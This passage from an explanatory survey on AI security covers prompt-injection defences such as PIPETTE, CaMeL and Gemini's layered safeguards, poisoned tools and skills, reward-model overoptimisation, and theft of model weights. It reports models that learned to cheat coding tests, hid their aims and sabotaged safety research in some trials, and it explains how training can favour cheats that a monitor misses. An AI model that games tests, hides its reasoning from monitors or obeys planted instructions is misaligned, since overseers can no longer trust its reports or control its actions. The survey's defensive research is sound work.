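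PIPETTE's attack program therefore gets an extra reward equal to 1 minus this score, but only when the attack works. A successful attack that scores 0.2 gets an extra 0.8, while a failed attack gets no extra reward, however original it is. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four rows of the table. But its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B, so this result does not show whether the variety of the attacks or their number made the difference. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they call lack of variety a likely cause, not the only one.

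*PIAtlas* (2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes and 34 techniques according to how the attacker constructs the instruction, and proposes judging a test by which classes it covers. Developers could then report their coverage in a way that others can check.

### What PIPETTE's training achieves

The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent learns from the attacks. Before each action, the model checks whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's request. The model may use information from the material, such as Bob's address, but may not accept new tasks from it.

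Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole run. An agent that forwards the private messages and an agent that merely gives up both get zero, though they need different corrections. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so PIPETTE can also score each token *y*:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{context},\ \text{note to ignore the injection})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid \text{context},\ \text{note to obey the injection})}$$

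Suppose the agent is filling in the recipient. If "Bob" has probability 0.6 with the first note and 0.1 with the second, its score is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes it more likely. An attacker's address with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 scores about −3.9. The notes are present only in training, so the finished agent must act without them.

The next table shows the complete method's results against the stronger of the two search-based attacks, and on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with no attack.

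| Model | Defence | Hijacked tasks out of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7 | 40% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 5 | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 28 | 94% |
| | SecOPD | 12 | 85% |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy only | 37 | 51% |
| | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 4 | 49% |

These are large improvements, and they barely reduce performance on ordinary work. A broader test tried each of five prewritten attacks on 420 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task. The attacks' average success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 33% to 0.5%. The instruction hierarchy gave little protection to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, although a larger model might apply the same ranking better.

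Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. That makes the tasks a severe test, but the sample is small, and one hijacked task in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The attacker, a model with only 4 billion parameters, adapted to the agent's responses but had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a full adaptive attack could do better.

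The record of earlier defences is a good reason to wait for such a test. *AutoPI* (2026) recounts that once attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, though the originally reported rates were mostly near zero. Any attack success rate therefore depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Against the unprotected Qwen3.6-27B, prewritten attacks succeeded 18% of the time on average in the broader test, while the stronger search averaged 70% on the 40 hard tasks.

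### CaMeL, step by step

Even a 0.5% success rate is worrying when an attacker can send more e-mails for free, since 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Architectural defences are therefore built on the assumption that a model will sometimes obey the attacker, and they limit the harm it can do when that happens.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant made of two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) uses the example of a reminder to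 Bob to explain the system.

| Step | What happens | What a planted instruction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the latest e-mail, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there | Nothing, because this model never sees the e-mail |
| Fetch | An interpreter, which is ordinary software, gets the e-mail and labels it with its source and permitted readers | Nothing |
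| Extract | The quarantined model reads the e-mail and must return something in the form of an e-mail address | Which address it returns |
| Label | The interpreter marks the address as derived from the e-mail | Nothing |
| Check | A policy allows the message if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise the system can ask the user | Whether the user has to answer a question |

The attacker cannot add a step that forwards other messages, because the program was complete before anyone opened the e-mail. He can still try to replace Bob's address with his own. Willison's original design did not prevent this substitution, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and the final check to block it. This protection does not depend on the quarantined model recognising an attack.

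Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend the system by checking the whole program before it runs. For an agent that pays claims, the rule might be

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient untrusted}\lor\text{amount untrusted})\big)$$

where **AG** means "at every point of every possible run". CaMeL would discover a violation only on reaching the payment, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT finds it in advance and tells the privileged model which path breaks the rule, so that it can write a better plan. The check simplifies loops and will therefore reject some safe plans.

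### The tasks CaMeL gives up

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. An assistant can copy the action items from Julia's latest e-mail into a to-do list because the plan is the same whatever the items are. If the user instead asks it to carry out the action items, it can't plan the steps without reading the e-mail. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this limit and deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

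Measurements of how CaMeL affects task completion vary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. When He and colleagues ran CaMeL on two small models, completion of ordinary tasks hardly changed, falling from 62% to 58% on Qwen3-4B and rising from 40% to 41% on Llama-3.1-8B. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that GPT-5.2 completed only 18 of 48 runs on the banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks on, about half the rate without them. Banking is probably a hard case, since paying a bill means sending money to an account number that comes from the bill. The estimate is also very uncertain, because it comes from only 16 tasks run three times each.

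In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL let through 1.7% of prewritten attacks and PIPETTE let through 0.5%. Under attack, the agent finished 37% of user tasks with CaMeL and 58% with PIPETTE. PIPETTE, the trained model, did better on both measures, but training works best against prewritten attacks. He and colleagues did not run their searching attacks against CaMeL, so the comparison leaves out the kind of attacker CaMeL was mainly designed to stop. The few attacks that got past CaMeL don't necessarily contradict its guarantee, which covers the steps an agent takes and where its data may go. A planted instruction can still make a summary false without breaking that guarantee. Tallam and Miller also note that an agent may leak a secret indirectly, for instance through the number of times it repeats a request.

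The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent separately is not enough if one agent's output becomes another's instructions. They instead send data between agents through a separate channel that preserves the data's labels, much like the slot in a parameterised query. Attacks in their tests succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the separate channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channel, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

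A developer can use both families of defence. Training would make attacks succeed less often, and CaMeL would limit what the successful ones can do. Limits on tools also help with other problems, such as a backdoor planted in pretraining or an agent that leaves its test environment without an attacker's help.

### Permissions and confirmations in a deployed agent

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a commercial agent with both kinds of safeguard. In its example, a user asks Gemini to find out why an electricity bill was so high. Gemini visits the supplier's website, reads old bills in the user's e-mail and writes a script to compare them.

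Some of the layers follow fixed rules. Gemini runs code and browses in an isolated virtual computer, and software outside the model restricts which web addresses it may open or send data to. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, it gives the user control of the browser. Other layers depend on models. Safety classifiers scan e-mails and web pages before they reach the planning model, and a model evaluates commands that the fixed rules cannot resolve. Another safeguard, the Action Safety Agent, compares each consequential action with the original request and the steps so far. If the action would have a serious effect, it prompts the user to confirm, even if the user has told Gemini to always allow a tool.

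This arrangement is sensible, and the rule on web addresses targets the route an attacker needs to send stolen data out. But this is the company's own description, and it doesn't include attack success rates or how often users must confirm something. If the Action Safety Agent is a model, as its name suggests, an injection might mislead it along with the planner.

People who see the same confirmation request many times a day start to approve it without reading, which the CaMeL paper calls user fatigue. Tallam and Miller suggest that the agent read ordinary information freely, ask for a light confirmation before changing the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and require stronger approval for payments and messages to outsiders. The confirmation should also show the actual recipient and amount, because a deceived model may describe its action misleadingly.

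Turning off confirmations makes other flaws more serious. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant in July 2026. Manifold rated it high severity under the default settings, and critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking for confirmation.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer. The insurer would not let a stranger who sends a claim letter use its payment system, so an agent that has just read the letter should not have free use of it either. David C also advises keeping records of failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failures may reveal them early.

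### Tools and skills from strangers

An agent's tools often come from other organisations. Many developers connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a server provides tools and descriptions of how to use them. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Tool descriptions and skills both put outside text into the part of the prompt that a model is most likely to follow. CaMeL doesn't protect against a hostile tool description, because its privileged model must rely on the descriptions to write a plan.

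Ox Security, a software security company, examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, 0% ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss much of the problem.

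These percentages describe components that Ox had already flagged, so they do not show how likely a randomly chosen tool is to be malicious. Ox sells security products, so an independent count would be more convincing. Its other findings help explain why checking is hard. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large library of JavaScript code. It also found that 67% ran on the publisher's computers, where a customer cannot inspect the code or notice when it changes. 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so comparing a new version with an older one would not have exposed them.

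A company can reduce the risk by running tools on its own computers, keeping them at a fixed version, and reviewing tool descriptions and skills as carefully as code. It should also give each tool only the access it needs. A calendar tool with a hostile description does much less harm if the agent using it cannot read the customer database.

### Whether the problem can be solved

SQL injection is an encouraging precedent because better defaults eventually made it rare, although attackers had known about it since the 1990s and David C dates its peak to around 2010. He doubts that prompt injection will end the same way, because detection, training and marking text as data are all attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions that the model does not have. Google also acknowledges that no detector catches every attempt.

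The CaMeL paper also says that it has not solved prompt injection, since somebody still has to write and maintain the policies, and users have to live with them. Willison nevertheless considers CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen, because it relies on ordinary security engineering instead of another model. Software around a model can guarantee that certain actions will not happen, at least for tasks that can be planned in advance, even if the model remains easy to fool. Nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for an assistant that reads a stranger's document and then decides freely what to do.

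David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. An insurer could still let its agent read claims and prepare payments, but have an employee release the money after seeing the original letter.

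## Reward models, judges and monitors as weak points

A reward model can fail without an outside attacker, because training finds and reinforces replies that the model scores too highly. Suppose the insurer trains its agent with a reward model that slightly overrates confident replies. Training makes high-scoring replies more probable, so the agent will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right, even if it has no intention to deceive.

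*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that most methods for aligning a main model rely on helper models to train or check it. FAR.AI judged that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit every machine learning system then doing a non-trivial task, including these helpers. If training also rewards the main model for exploiting its helper, the helper must be accurate on whatever unusual outputs training produces, which good average accuracy does not ensure.

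FAR.AI rated five methods on two separate questions: whether the main model could exploit the helper, and whether it had an incentive to.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which models help people judge work that is too hard for them | Medium | High | High |
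| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification and imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In RLHF, a model is trained to maximize the reward model's score, which creates a strong incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. Scalable oversight, in which helper models assist a human evaluator, has the same problem. The helpers may stop the main model from fooling the person, but they don't protect against outputs that fool both the person and the helpers. Training a model to imitate human examples removes this incentive because the model isn't rewarded for going beyond them, but it also limits performance to roughly human level.

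In the fourth method, a model answers a hard question by putting easier ones to copies of itself, and a new model is trained to imitate the combined answer. The model has a lot of information about its copies' weaknesses, but because its goal is a correct answer, it has a strong incentive to avoid them. One bad answer could still corrupt the others. Auditing tools are safer because the main model isn't directly rewarded for fooling them and has few chances to practise. Some incentive remains, because a developer whose model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again.

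FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective, and they are easy to dispute. The separation of ability from incentive is more useful, because a developer can often remove an incentive by changing what goes into the reward, whereas making a helper robust is an unsolved research problem. FAR.AI guessed that this problem had a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35% chance of never being solved.

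### How a weak program beat KataGo

FAR.AI's main evidence came from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. (They are a different group from the OpenAI researchers who studied emergent misalignment.) KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program then explores possible continuations. Search is usually measured in visits, or positions examined, per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

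The attacking program started with random parameters and trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access the network's parameters. The first version learned to make KataGo end the game too early when KataGo played without search. Training this version took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent this attack and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and captured the whole ring before KataGo detected the danger.

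The second attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

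*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first was to train on hand-made ring positions. KataGo's developer had already done this, so the team attacked the resulting networks. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning. The third was to build a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The next table adds a result for the December 2023 network, taken from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same work.

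| Program attacked | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

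Each adversarially trained network was good at resisting the attacks it had trained on, but a new attacker could still beat it. The defences did increase the computation that attackers needed. One attacker that used little computation won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, but only 4% at 4,096. Another won 42% at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much computation as the defender.

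In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that several of the supposedly new attacks still used a ring. One stubborn flaw may be a smaller problem than an endless supply of different ones, but KataGo had not learned to avoid the ring after years of examples, which a human beginner can do after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues also found one attack that used no ring, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. They think training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

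### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The program is far better than any human, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and playing well already requires planning for a hostile opponent. If robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings.

However, Go programs may also have a special weakness. They learn by playing copies of themselves, and those games rarely require them to evaluate large rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect this kind of training caused the flaw, since two very different types of network shared it. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on text from a huge number of people, so it is less likely to have exactly this kind of gap.

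The procedure used to attack the Go network carries over to reward models better than the flaw it found does. The attacker tried many strategies against a frozen network and kept the ones that won. Reinforcement learning does much the same to a reward model, trying many outputs and reinforcing those that score well, even though the developer isn't trying to find an exploit.

Language models also differ from Go programs in that an attack can partly succeed. *CHASE* (2026) describes three rounds in which an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. On five attacks not used in training, the defender's average harm score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115. The newly trained attackers succeeded more often in each round, but what they obtained became less useful. In Go, a narrow win counts as much as any other, so the same progress would have looked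 like failure. These results concern refusals, but a reward model's mistakes can also be large or small, and a developer can tolerate many small ones.

Whether a reward model is good enough also depends on how far training moves the assistant from its starting point. The Go attacker began with random moves and had no limit on how strangely it could play, whereas an assistant begins as a model that already writes sensible text, and developers often penalise it for moving too far from that model.

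### Too much optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models that are now obsolete. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the true reward. Smaller reward models then learned from up to 90,000 of its comparisons. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. As *n* grows, the true reward follows

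$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL is the divergence between the answers that the process selects and those that the original model would give, so *d* measures how far selection has moved the output. The constant α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes catch up. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the formula gives:

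| Distance *d* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to choose from (*n*) | 6 | 150 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10⁴³ |
| True reward | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 5 and returns to zero by *d* = 10, but the small reward model's score keeps rising. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. The last two columns are illustrations, since nobody can generate that many answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2. Some of their curves turned down within that range because β was larger relative to α.

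Part of the shortfall comes from ordinary noise. An answer may have the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it by chance. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution and vary equally, about half of any gain in the score is real. This noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

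Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of main model, and the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement over stopping earlier, but they warned that this may depend on their settings. They expected that none of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and said the formulas might fail for models that could.

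### Can fresh feedback keep up?

A reward model only has to be right about the texts that the current model writes. If the model learns an exploit during training, people will see the strange answers, mark them down and retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means the developer must pay for more human judgements.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning supports this reply to some extent. A single run gives *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*). If the developer covers the same distance in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the true reward rises by

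$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 4, one long run gives a true reward of about 1.2, while four shorter ones give 4.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

More recent work suggests that the cost of keeping up could grow quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward, Δ, that a set of comparisons can support:

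$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The developer learns only about the answers that were compared, so as the pool of answers grows, picking the best one eventually becomes guesswork.

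If *p* is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a *K* of about 7.6, and 10 million support about 12.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit on the gain by only about 27%. Once *pM* is large, each extra unit of *K* requires nearly three times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relation on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They collected all the comparisons in advance, without regard to what the model would later write. Feedback on the model's current answers may be much more useful, but they leave that question for future work.

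Some developers train the main model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that performance in these methods still followed the same formula as in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Correcting for the models' bias towards long answers did not solve the overoptimization problem. This is what one would expect if the main difficulty is a shortage of reliable comparisons, which skipping the reward model does not fix.

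People can also corrupt the comparisons on purpose. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that dishonest annotators could plant a backdoor in preference data that passed through the reward model into the finished assistant. The attack required false labels on roughly 5% of the comparisons, which would be 5,000 in a dataset of 100,000. That is far more than the few hundred documents that can affect pretraining, probably because the behaviour has to survive two separate stages of learning. A developer also has a better chance of noticing false labels than someone filtering the open web has of noticing poisoned documents, because it knows who its annotators are and can give some of the same comparisons to several people.

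### When cheating on a test spreads

The automatic tests that developers use to reward coding can also have gaps, so a model may learn to pass a test without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. This would be mainly a nuisance if it only produced bad code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on tests during training could also misbehave in unrelated situations. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests it could cheat. After it learned to cheat, it reasoned about concealing its aims in about half its answers to a simple question about its goals, and it tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of one set of trials. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chats but not in all its work as an agent.

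Anthropic found three remedies: closing the gaps in the tests, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it apparently no longer learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. This fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. Whether learning to cheat leads to broad misalignment depends on the setting, though. It did not in the model that OpenAI had earlier trained to cheat on coding tasks.

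*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The training used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that honest solutions would fail, and the instructions included hints about cheating. The models were then checked for bad behaviour in two workplace scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, and in conversations run by Petri, the automated auditing tool. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they were clearly more misaligned than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated.

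They mainly wanted to know whether a developer could provide the inoculation in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The overall scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would all score higher than the other five about once in 126 tries.

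Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views that the models had not connected with it before, the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. A developer who only asked the first model what it believed would have concluded that the inoculation worked.

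Not all the evidence supports inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny mention a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models tested. Preventing the cheating is still more dependable, because it doesn't require predicting how the model will interpret its training.

### Better graders and human checks

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes finding gaps in automatic tests before a model in training does. One program looks for ways to pass a test without doing the task, another repairs the test, and they repeat this many times. A repair for one task can be reused in others. The attacking program can read the test's code, and the hope is that tests hardened against a weak attacker with this access will also withstand a stronger one without it.

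This resembles the nine rounds in Go, which should make developers cautious. But many tests for code are ordinary software. Once a programmer fixes a flaw in such a test, it stays fixed, whereas a retrained neural network may still be vulnerable to a slight variation of the same attack. Developers should therefore use ordinary software for as much of the grading as possible and keep model judges for the parts that software can't check.

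People can find a common cheat by reviewing a small sample of the answers that an automatic grader accepted. But if only one answer in a thousand contains a cheat, they need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Cheating can also spread quickly. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, nearly every model trained on the documents had learned to cheat after 10 to 15 training steps, so a review at the end of training would have come too late. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on answers with unusually high scores, where successful exploits tend to collect.

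When reviewers find an exploit, they need to fix the model as well as the grader, because the model has already learned from the false reward. FAR.AI suggested returning the model to an earlier saved version and repeating the training with the corrected grader. This takes more computation, but the resulting model will never have been rewarded for that exploit. The method depends on people recognising the exploit, and they may miss it. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

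### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer who finds a good monitor will be tempted to train against it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 90 of those cases. If the developer penalises what the monitor catches, those 90 will become rare. The 10 it misses still get the full reward, so training will make cheats like them more common. If they grow to 100, the model will cheat as often as before without the monitor detecting it.

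Leaving the monitor out of training avoids this, but the developer's decisions can bring back some of the pressure. Suppose a developer's method always produces bad models, and a final check misses 10% of them. If the developer keeps changing small details and retrying, and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten models passes is about 65%. A developer can limit this risk by keeping one test in reserve and treating a failure as a reason to find the cause before training again. FAR.AI also recommends using several different kinds of monitor and preventing the main model from querying them. Using several kinds helps less if they all make the same mistakes.

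A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is particularly valuable to monitor because it may reveal a plan to cheat before the model acts. If a grader penalizes bad thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides chains of thought from the automated graders it uses in training. This removes the direct incentive to write misleading reasoning, but it also gives up a training signal that might have stopped some cheating early. The protection is incomplete because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other. Developers report that monitoring chains of thought is becoming less reliable, so they also need to check what a model actually did, for example by comparing the files it changed with the task it was given.

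## Protecting weights, outputs and test environments

Most of the safeguards described so far run as separate programs on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the safety classifiers, monitors and account limits behind. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of a company document. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, after tests showed a large advance in its ability to attack computer systems. Fable 5 is on general release behind classifiers that block more kinds of request than Mythos 5's do, but anyone who stole its weights would have the same model as Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

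Training puts a model's refusals in its weights, so someone who steals the weights gets the refusals too, but can remove them by fine-tuning, as anyone can with an openly released model. The developer can't see how the thief uses the copy, cut off access to it or retrain it.

A stolen copy is also cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how its parameters fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

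Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, doubts that guardrails stop sophisticated users, because they can run open models that are already good enough for many attacks. He has a point, so the harm from a theft depends on what the stolen model can do that open ones can't, and theft matters most in the months before open models catch up.

### RAND's five security levels

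RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. The methods include cracking passwords, bribing an employee, getting a spy hired and, at the extreme, a military takeover. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to stop each group. Every level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

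| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
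| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

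Up to SL2, a company mainly has to apply well-known security practices thoroughly. SL3 is harder because the thief may be an employee whose job requires access to the model, so the company has to provide software that lets researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software for the most important protections, because a state may know of flaws that the software's maker has not found.

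Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights without blocking normal answers, because weights are very large and answers are small. Copying a 2-terabyte model out of a data centre would take about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time, and a busy service may have to send out more than a megabyte per second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

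They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Public evidence can't settle this, because states' most advanced operations mostly stay secret. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since offered a first version of a standard for that level.

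Protecting a model's weights, even perfectly, does not protect the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, July 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. The methods are harder to guard than the weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

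### Where developers stand, and who has checked

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes its models will remain highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to ai.rud.is, the protection described in the company's August risk report covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can stop those insiders or states.

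The company lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data and a list of programs allowed to run. But the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which, so an outsider can't tell how far to trust any one control.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but companies evidently don't fit neatly into one level. SL3 may be slightly generous to Anthropic, since that level is supposed to deal with insiders. However, Anthropic's list of allowed programs is an SL4 measure, though it limits outgoing data through its network, where SL4 requires hardware.

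Other developers say more about the security they might adopt than about what they have done. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, Google DeepMind recommends between SL2 and SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with about SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, but nothing holds the company to these recommendations. OpenAI's policy requires extra security during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company releases it, but Attack Surface AI found the details vague or missing. Anthropic now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. That is understandable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, none has to commit first.

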